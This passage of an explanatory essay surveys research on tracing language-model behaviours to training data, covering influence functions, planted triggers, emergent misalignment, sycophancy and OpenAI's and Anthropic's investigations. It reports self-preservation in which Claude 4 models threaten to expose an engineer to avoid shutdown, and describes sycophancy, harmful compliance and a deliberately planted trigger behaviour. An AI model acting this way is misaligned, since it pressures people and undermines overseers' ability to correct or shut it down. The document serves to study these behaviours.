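- The influence function also gives zero, because the finished model fits page B perfectly and the page's gradient has vanished.

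*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured the sources of the gap between influence estimates and retraining in real networks. Most of the gap arose because the formula calculates something different from retraining. It starts from the finished model, includes a damping term that holds the weights near their present values, and ignores the extra training that a half-trained model would get if training resumed. Approximation errors were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

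Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the effect of small changes near the finished model, which is also what Grosse and colleagues later set out to estimate for language models. That conclusion is a good defence of the mathematics, and the estimates can still help someone find mislabelled examples. But a developer who plans to delete a page and retrain from scratch needs to know how the retrained model will differ, which is a separate question.

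Predicting what happens when the data are replaced with a different mixture is a separate question. Matlin and colleagues point out that text which helped a model acquire an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that has contributed nothing so far may become useful later. For example, even if a school worksheet taught a model to multiply doses by body weight, adding more worksheets to the next mixture may not help.

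### Looking for twenty harmful examples

Most tests on language models use fine-tuning, where the datasets are small and researchers can add examples meant to cause a particular behavior. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers and up to 230 harmless examples. They then took a new harmful answer from the model and used each method to estimate which training example had influenced it most.

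When half the training examples were harmful, three influence methods each identified a harmful one at least 92 percent of the time on Llama 2. When 8 percent were harmful, they succeeded 0.1, 0.3 and 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for picking at random. On Mistral, they succeeded between 10 and 21 percent of the time. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of a training example and its output, succeeded 97.7 percent of the time on Llama 2 and 96 percent on Mistral. In one case, where the model had explained how to commit insider trading, the influence methods selected examples about recycling paper and linear regression, while the simpler method selected instructions for identity theft.

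Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones, and their results support this for the group as a whole. Llama 2 complied with 90.48 percent of new harmful requests after training on the mixture and 0.48 percent after training on harmless examples alone. In another of their tasks, a method had to match a sentence expressing an emotion to training sentences expressing the same emotion. The assumption is weaker there because a model could learn to recognise anger partly from examples of joy.

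They give three reasons for the failures. First, the Hessian of a fine-tuned model contains so little information for its size that, after damping, its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying by it then has almost no effect, which would explain why methods with and without a Hessian scored so similarly. Second, gradients become unreliable as fine-tuning converges. Third, the size of a change in the weights indicates little about behaviour, since training on harmless and on harmful data changed Llama 2's weights by the same amount.

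That last argument is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. The influence function multiplies the change in each weight by that weight's effect on the behaviour, so it accounts for the direction of the change as well as its size. Two changes of the same size can have very different effects if their directions differ. Li and colleagues also didn't test EK-FAC, the approximation Grosse and colleagues used.

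Jiao and colleagues did include it, along with a wider range of tasks, and no method was best on all of them. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked the unsafe ones first. With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, EK-FAC scored 0.609. When they added examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request, its score fell to 0.334, because a refusal looks much like the answer it is meant to replace. The score of WildGuard, a classifier already trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

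Influence methods did better at tracing facts when word matching was no longer enough to find the supporting documents. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in those documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a coherent false fact. On a small Pythia model, the BM25 search formula found 30.5 percent of the supporting documents in its top 50 results, EK-FAC found 46.5 percent, and the best influence method found 50 percent. Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model also changed its factual answers most when an influence method had ranked the documents.

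### Invented facts and repeated documents

These benchmarks differ in so many ways that it's hard to see why a method does well on one and badly on another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to change one property at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned each one from the documents that taught it. The test questions used a different format from those documents.

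Their measure, recall, is the share of a fact's *N* true documents among the *N* highest-ranked. With one document per fact, TRAK, which compresses gradients with a random projection, scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC scored 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding documents that copied the format of the questions but described irrelevant functions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero.

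BM25 did well in all of these tests because the invented functions had unique names, so searching for a name found the right documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut. Comparing internal representations had worked very well for Li and colleagues, because harmful requests resemble one another. It did badly here because the questions were deliberately written to look unlike the documents that answered them.

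Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two steps in the calculation. One is the choice of loss. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues replaced it, when computing gradients for the scores, with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Differentiating both with respect to *p* gives

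−1/*p* for cross-entropy, and −1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for negative log-odds

so the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − *p* times the other. Suppose a leaflet contains the age limit "eight", which the trained model predicts with probability 0.99, and the word "Wednesday", which it predicts with probability 0.1. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient for "eight" by 0.01 and the gradient for "Wednesday" by 0.9. This makes sense in training, because there is no point in adjusting the weights for a token the model already gets right. But an auditor wants to find the sentence that taught the model "eight", and the better the model has learned it, the fainter the signal becomes. The same thing happened to page B in the two-weight model. Repetition probably makes it worse, since 50 documents teach a fact more firmly than one.

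The other step is averaging. If five tokens in a 500-token document carry the fact and each has a score of 1, they add only 0.01 to the document's average, and random variation in the other 495 can easily exceed that. Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens, which would raise the average in this example to at least 0.5. For the simplest gradient method, on a dataset with 50 documents per fact and distracting text, this change alone raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30. Changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

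The repaired scores no longer follow from the derivation of the influence function, which requires the gradient of the model's training loss, cross-entropy. Only experiments can therefore justify them, and Yu and colleagues ran a removal test on an older set of real facts. They deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight different random seeds and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. The largest deletion lowered accuracy by 8 percent with standard TRAK scores and by 40 percent with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30 to 46 percent with both changes. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, perhaps because the evidence in these documents was less concentrated.

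This is good evidence that the new scores find documents the model depends on. However, the experiments used only one-token answers, and an auditor would have to choose how many tokens to keep without knowing the right number.

### Deleting toxic pages

A behaviour such as rudeness is a harder test because no single sentence teaches it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a Pythia model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They scored every document for its influence on toxic text, deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10 percent of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half lowered it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

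Whole documents were the wrong unit to score, because a page of several thousand tokens might contain only one abusive sentence. Many pages also scored highly because of punctuation or words like "the", which appear in both toxic and harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens, subtracting each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They looked for documents with many high-scoring tokens and selected 2 percent of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the highest-scoring ones.

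Then, instead of deleting these tokens, they trained new models to avoid them. The loss became

−Σ log *p*(ordinary tokens) + Σ log *p*(selected tokens)

which falls as ordinary tokens become more likely and selected tokens less likely. They had each model continue a prompt 25 times and recorded the most toxic continuation. Its average toxicity fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 across four models with up to a billion weights. The larger models paid for this in fluency.

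The result is useful to a developer, but it's weak evidence about causes. A model trained to avoid abusive words will produce fewer of them, regardless of where it would otherwise have learned them. Matlin and colleagues make the similar, more general point that an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. They also note that Coalson and colleagues leave open whether a classifier that needs little compute could have selected tokens just as well, once the compute used for the influence scores is counted.

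One of Coalson and colleagues' comparisons suggests that deletion could work. They used an ordinary toxicity classifier to find toxic documents and replaced them with clean text, which lowered the same model's toxicity score by 39 percent, from 0.557 to 0.339. The comparison favored the classifier because it also scored the results. Even so, redundancy can't fully explain why deleting high-influence documents had such a small effect, and poor rankings must be part of the reason.

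### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on wrong advice about cars may give harmful answers about medicine, or describe cruel plans when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Harmless versions of the same data don't have this effect. One explanation is that the bad examples strengthen an "evil" persona that the model had already learned to imitate.

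Kowal and colleagues removed high-scoring examples from such datasets, but half the examples in the datasets were harmless, so a method could succeed by separating bad examples from harmless ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether some bad examples matter more than others. They trained a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and another model rated its answers to 44 questions. They then tried various ways of choosing which fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

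| Examples removed (20 percent) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores therefore predicted the direction of real changes better than judgments of how harmful each example looked. They were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence and trained separate models on each tenth, the rate of misaligned answers tended to fall from the most influential tenth to the least.

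In another experiment, they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did so less well, yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. This is a reason for caution about tests like Li and colleagues', which grade a method on whether it finds the examples that look harmful, because the most harmful-looking examples aren't always the ones that change the model most.

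But a model trained without the most influential fifth of the bad advice still gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. Training on a random 5 percent of the advice produced roughly the full effect. A hospital that found bad examples in its assistant's fine-tuning data should remove all of them, because removing only the highest-scoring ones would leave most of the problem.

The scores also didn't explain what made an example influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the link was only moderate, and choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The rankings also didn't transfer reliably between models. Scores from different models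 were sometimes negatively correlated, and filtering Olmo's data worked best with Olmo's own scores. Part of the difference between examples may be how strongly they teach the narrow lesson of giving bad career advice, since a model trained on the least influential fifth also learned that lesson less well.

### A planted cause in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training data are answers the model wrote itself, known as rollouts. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion weights to see whether attribution could find its source. After a short supervised warm-up, Nautiyal gave a reward bonus to some early rollouts that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

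In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had received the bonus and retrained. This reduced the behaviour's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect in any run. Conditions for attribution were therefore close to ideal, because the behaviour had a concentrated cause that a removal test could confirm.

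About 40 percent of the rollouts that the attribution methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9 percent for random choice. But Nautiyal also ranked training steps by gradient size alone, without specifying what behaviour to look for. This control scored 42.2, 39.6 and 38.5 percent in the three runs, matching or beating the best attribution method in two of them.

The training algorithm explains why. For each prompt, the model writes a group of four answers, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the others:

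advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the first three answers get an advantage of −0.5 and the last gets 1.5. The update then makes the last answer more likely. If all four rewards are 0, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the weights. The bonus produced gradients by making the rewards differ between answers, so large gradients marked the steps where the bonus was active, whatever behaviour it rewarded.

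Nautiyal then tried to tell individual rollouts apart. By that point in training the model nearly always wrote "QZXBT" when prompted, so any method that favoured typical answers would seem to find the behaviour. After a correction for this, the attribution method ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it 48.6, 62.4 and 62.9 percent of the time in the three runs. Guessing would give 50 percent. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the figure fell from 62.4 to 52.6 percent. The behaviour appeared in 100, 40 and 70 percent of test answers after three runs with identical settings. An auditor who used a single run could have concluded either that the method beat guessing or that it did not.

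The gradient of the nonsense word alone did point in a consistent direction in all three runs, as long as Nautiyal measured it where the word occurred in real answers. This agrees with what Yu and Coalson found about tokens and whole documents. The result is less encouraging for a trait such as flattery, which is spread over a whole answer. Nautiyal tested one planted word in a small model, and scored new answers because the logs did not include the text of the originals. A developer who wants to audit reinforcement learning should at least save that text.

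### When to rely on the scores

Influence scores are most reliable for fine-tuned models, for behaviours that come from a small set of training examples, and for developers who can afford to retrain. They are a reasonable way to decide which examples to remove first. Ilyas and Engstrom's exact method predicted the effects of small removals almost perfectly in such settings, so the large errors elsewhere are not inevitable. For a fact that many pages repeat, or a general attitude learned in pretraining, a high score is only a reason to investigate an example further.

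Before acting on an influence score, a developer should remove the same amount of data in several other ways: at random, by word search, with a classifier, and by gradient size. If these removals change the behaviour as much as removing the high-scoring data does, the influence calculation has added nothing. Each comparison needs several runs, and the developer should check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks.

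Researchers don't yet know whether the scores work for pretraining, but one experiment could do much to help settle the question. They would pretrain an open model on ordinary text containing a few invented facts and attitudes, some planted on one page and some on thousands. They would publish the size of the change that the scores predict for each removal, then remove the data and retrain from scratch. The predictions should also cover natural behaviours, such as caution about medicines, because nobody knows in advance which pages taught the model those.

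This need not cost much for a small model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens would need about one two-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest Olmo 3, or around $1,500 per run at the same prices. Eight runs for each of five ways of choosing data to remove, plus eight with nothing removed, would cost about $70,000, excluding the scores. Repeating the experiment at two or three larger sizes would show whether the predictions get worse as models grow, which matters most for models too expensive for anyone to retrain.

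Matlin and colleagues propose a different comparison, which tests whether attribution is useful. They would turn attribution results into general rules for choosing data, then test those rules on new text against methods that need less compute. Each approach would get the same total compute, including any used to discover the rules. Attribution could perform worse in this comparison even if it identifies causes correctly. A removal test on a small model would help interpret such a result, because it can distinguish a bad estimate of influence from a bad idea about what makes data valuable.

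## Can values be traced as facts can?

A page can state that doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children under eight, but values rarely come from a single statement. A model may be cautious about children's medicines because thousands of training examples showed caution, because a scoring program rewarded caution, or because it learned from pretraining how sensible doctors talk. It could learn to be cautious without reading a sentence that recommends caution.

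In spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an investigation into an unwanted behavior in its own models. Both companies could inspect their training data, rewards and intermediate models, which few outsiders can do, so the investigations give a good idea of how much a well-equipped auditor can find out.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal tic. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff began checking phrases the model used often, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include that word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases showed only that something had changed around the time of the launch.

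Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were especially common among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy". This setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. This very strong correlation has several possible explanations. The setting's system prompt asked for playful language, which might have been enough to cause it. People who want a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Neither explanation accounts for the third of goblin mentions that occurred under other settings.

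OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Because both answers were to the same task, the difference can't come from tasks that invite goblins also earning high scores. But an answer with a goblin may be more playful in other ways too. An engineer could isolate the word's effect by changing "goblin" to "bug" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

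OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared without the prompt. It tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one condition to the other. That is plausible, but the two rates would also have risen together if another part of training had encouraged the words in both conditions. The habit could have spread through fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

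In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This is causal evidence about the setting, but it provides little evidence about the reward. GPT-5.5 never had the setting and still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the setting's prompt can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it gives no figures for a model trained afterward. Because it made both changes, a drop in creature words wouldn't show which one had worked. A proper removal test would need two training runs that differed only in the reward.

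The reward is still very probably a cause. Reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded answers more common, and Nautiyal planted a nonsense word in a model in much the same way. But mentions of goblins are unusually easy to trace because a program can count them. If the same models had become slightly more reluctant to recommend antibiotics, counting a single word would not have revealed it.

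A good record of the reward would not have revealed the problem in advance either. The reward's stated purpose, to encourage a nerdy personality, was accurate, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to encourage mentions of goblins.

### Why Claude blackmailed an engineer

Anthropic investigated a more serious habit. In one of its tests, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

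1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged this behaviour.
2. Some other part of training, such as the part that builds skills, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI.

They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 was ordinary chats, while in the test the model acts on its own with software tools. The model also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had learned good conduct as part of one character.

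Kutasov and colleagues also argue that if training rewards had caused the problem, more reinforcement learning should have made it worse, but the problem lessened. This is reasonable evidence against the first explanation but weak evidence against the second, because they ran the experiment only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they had picked as the most likely to help, and left out the tasks that build skills.

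They then tried several kinds of extra training. The first three rows of this table show averages across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and the last row shows results for blackmail alone.

| Extra training material | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also discusses its ethical reasons | 22% | about 3% |
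| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

The difference between 15 and 3 percent suggests that reasons matter in training data as well as in records. In both cases every transcript showed the right action, but the model learned much more from the ones that gave reasons for it.

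The last row is the most relevant to origin. The stories resembled pretraining text and were not about blackmail, so they presumably worked by changing what the model expected of AIs in general. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned its earlier expectations from science fiction.

But the success of new stories doesn't prove that old stories caused the behaviour. The earlier example of a model that predicts the mean of its training data shows why. The model predicts 4 whether it trains on 1, 2, 3 and 10 or on four 4s. Adding four zeros lowers the prediction to 2 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal whether an outlier was pulling the mean up. Removing the largest number does, because the first prediction falls to 2 and the second stays at 4. Anthropic's stories are like the zeros. Training on ethical advice also worked very well, but that doesn't show that bad advice columns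 had taught Claude to blackmail people.

The news site Silicon Canals made this mistake in an article that presented internet science fiction as the proven cause, and it published a correction in October 2026. The article had also overgeneralised from a 96 percent blackmail rate, which Claude Opus 4 reached in one constructed scenario. The corrected version adds that later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test, so their very low blackmail rates could partly reflect familiarity with it.

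### Taking the old stories out

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment needed to follow up on Anthropic's result. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary web text and others on text with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining documents, including hostile descriptions of other intelligent non-humans. Its targets included Hal, the spaceship computer that came up when Grosse and colleagues traced a model's reluctance to be shut down.

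The models then answered thousands of questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. On one set of questions, filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, and on another from 40 to 22 percent. Text about AI therefore seems to make models choose misaligned actions more often, but most of the misaligned choices remained after filtering. The filter also removed research papers and news along with fiction, so the drop can't be attributed to fiction alone.

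Adding text gave less consistent results. When synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs made up 1 percent of the training data, misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on questions about the situations in those documents, but did not change on other questions. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, lowering the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent before post-training.

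Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, using about 20,000 processor-hours. Choosing between two written options is also very different from sending a threatening email. Still, the study is a real removal test of a value learned in pretraining, and such tests are very rare.

### Looking for copied moral reasoning

A much less demanding approach is to check whether a model copies its moral judgments from its training data. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave an Olmo 2 model moral dilemmas and used OLMoTrace to search for its answers in the training data. In more than 26,000 English answers, about 3.1 percent of the tokens matched training text word for word. The matches were mostly in the intermediate reasoning and seldom in the final decision. Right and wrong judgments contained almost the same amount of matching text.

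Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from many sources rather than reproducing memorised judgments. They are probably right, but word matching is a poor test of this. In these tasks the model decides whether an action is permissible, and searching for the word "permissible" can't identify a particular source. Word matching also misses reworded sources, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't establish a cause.

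They also report that models reason in similar ways in different languages, though their answers match different training documents. Answers in English and Russian, for example, mostly matched pages in the same language. If the same model did both, this would suggest that one value can have many separate sources. But they analysed the moral reasoning of a Qwen model and traced the sources of an Olmo model, so the two findings may not both hold for either model.

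### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied one form of it in a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, and then objected with replies such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The model abandoned its correct answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after preference tuning.

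Blank and colleagues found no preference pairs in which the better-rated answer gives in to the user, which would have been the obvious source of the model's sycophancy. Only 4 percent of the roughly 260,000 pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones, in 5.9 percent of cases against 6.4. Removing 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had flagged barely changed the model's sycophancy, while about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce all of it.

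They found the cause by looking at who had written the answers. In nearly half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written the rejected one. In effect, preference tuning on these pairs gives an answer *y* the reward

ln(*p*_large(*y*) / *p*_small(*y*))

where each *p* is the probability that the model in question would write *y*. The student therefore moves towards whatever the large model does more often than the tiny one. That includes reasoning well, but the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection.

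Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. They also swapped the labels on the original pairs, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones. Training on the original labels had produced 35 percent sycophancy, and training on the swapped labels produced 0.6 percent on the same text. Swapping also teaches the student to imitate a much weaker model, which changes more than its sycophancy, but the two results together are convincing.

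An auditor could read every pair and find nothing wrong, as in subliminal learning. A one-line record of which model wrote which answers would have been far more useful.

### Disagreement about the stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference tuning is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models with three sets of questions. After only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference tuning. On maths and medical questions, Olmo 3 gave up correct answers in 60.5 percent of cases before preference tuning and 63.8 percent after it.

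Blank and colleagues made short objections, while Yang and colleagues had another model write rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. Preference tuning may mainly reduce the pressure needed to change the model's answer, in which case a test with strong rebuttals would show little difference. Using both kinds of objection on the same questions could test this.

The studies agree that Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers after preference tuning on its own data. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with new ones from the large and tiny Qwen models, preference tuning more than doubled the rate at which Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers. So for this kind of sycophancy, the choice of teacher models seems to matter more than the training stage. Preference tuning can affect other kinds differently. Yang and colleagues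 found that it raised Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions from about 85 to 92 percent.

Many people blame sycophancy on human raters, who they think reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three collections of human judgments. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but much of this difference came from cases where the user was right. For mistaken moral claims, raters in one collection favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in another slightly favoured disagreement. "Human preferences" is therefore too vague an origin to be much use to an auditor, who would need to know which people rated the answers and what instructions they were given.

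Some sycophancy comes from a model's context rather than its training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An auditor should check the model's context before looking for a cause in its training data.

### Why refusal is easier to trace

The attribution method that failed on sycophancy had worked on a different behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes a fault in an Olmo 2 model. After preference tuning, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they included an instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

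Xiao and Aranguri represented the fault as a direction in the model's activations, which they calculated by subtracting the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the fault's. In the top-ranked pairs, as in those that Goodfire traced in Olmo 3, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

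Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78 percent. Removing all the answers from the four worst of the 20 models that generated the data reduced it by 84 percent. As with sycophancy, knowing which source the answers came from was at least as useful as ranking them one by one.

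Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried the same kind of removal on seven habits of an Olmo 3 model, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning politically left and telling people that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they used several methods to find the 10 or 25 percent of fine-tuning examples most responsible for it, then removed those examples and retrained the model. This rarely worked better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of all the documents didn't make the model say it less. Stripping the bold formatting from the training documents didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

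Refusal was the exception, because removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems brought it back. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other habits.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a whole assistant character before fine-tuning, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work will bring it out. The model seems to have learned to refuse separately, during fine-tuning. The idea of an already learned character fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, that the model fell back on a character it had learned earlier. Rosser and Lee used only 1 percent of the fine-tuning data and trained a small addition to the weights, so full-scale training might give different results. Their methods did work on a dataset they had mixed with bad financial advice, which suggests that broken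 tools didn't cause the failures.

### Where a villain's character comes from

If fine-tuning brings out characters that a model learned in pretraining, an auditor might look for the pages it learned them from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. They compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same fields, and looked for features that the harmful advice had strengthened.

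One feature in Google's Gemma 3 responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. When it was turned up in a model trained on good advice, 62 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after training on harmful advice. The feature therefore affects behaviour, at least when someone turns it up artificially.

The feature's origin is much less certain. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated features like this one, and found many stories about villains, domination and coercion near the top. They then trained models on those documents. No run produced more than 5 percent misaligned answers, and in the run with the most, about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same documents produced more misaligned answers, up to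 10.4 percent in Gemma 3. Pairs written from random documents produced 4 percent under the same settings, so both the subject and the format seem to matter.

None of this shows that stories about villains created the feature. The training data for these models is secret, so the researchers had to use documents from another model's corpus. A model that can recognise villains will respond strongly to a story about one, wherever it learned to recognise them.

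### Forecasting values from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict how a dataset will change a model before anyone trains the model on it. They collected results for 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 faults, including deception and sycophancy. In their system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how coherently it encourages a particular fault and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A formula combines these ratings with how often the fault usually appears and how prone the model already is to it.

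Given one case in which a fault appeared and one in which it didn't, the system gave the case with the fault a higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Leading models that only read a sample of the data and made a forecast scored between 48 and 65 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

The forecasts are useful as a warning, but they don't identify the source of a particular value. The formula relies almost entirely on the rating for bad behaviour in general, so it mostly detects bad datasets. The researchers had also planted faults in most of the datasets. Filtering ordinary training data by the ratings usually improved the models' scores on multiple-choice tests, but showed no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. The system would probably miss a cause like the one Blank and colleagues found, because each of those pairs looks harmless to a reader.

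### Tracing a value to a decision

The evidence on whether values can be traced is mixed. Removing the suspected data greatly reduced harmful compliance in Olmo 2, but sycophancy persisted after 60,000 suspicious pairs were removed, and Rosser and Lee's results also count against traceability. Searching for individual examples may be the wrong approach to values, because several of these behaviours had a fairly clear origin in a decision about training: OpenAI rewarded a playful style, Olmo 3's developers paired a large teacher with a tiny one, and Anthropic's safety data left out software tools.

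Decisions are also much easier to test than documents. A training corpus may contain billions of documents, while the main post-training decisions would probably fit in a long spreadsheet. A developer can reverse one decision, repeat the later stages and see what changes. If a hospital's assistant is too reluctant to recommend antibiotics, its developer should list the rewards, teacher models, rating instructions and filters that could have affected medical answers before ranking training examples. This approach won't help much with values from pretraining, because reversing a decision there means building the model again.

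Facts are often easier to trace than values because an auditor can at least search for a page that states them. This advantage shrinks when many pages state the same fact. If thousands of pages give the age limit for tetracycline, no one page is the source of the model's answer. The best available explanation may then be a decision about what training data to include, such as medical websites, as it may be for a value.

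### Constitutions and model specifications

Some developers write down the values they want a model to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Like MYCIN's rules, such a document can have named authors, dated versions and stated reasons. But MYCIN executed its rules directly, while the document affects a model's values mainly through training.

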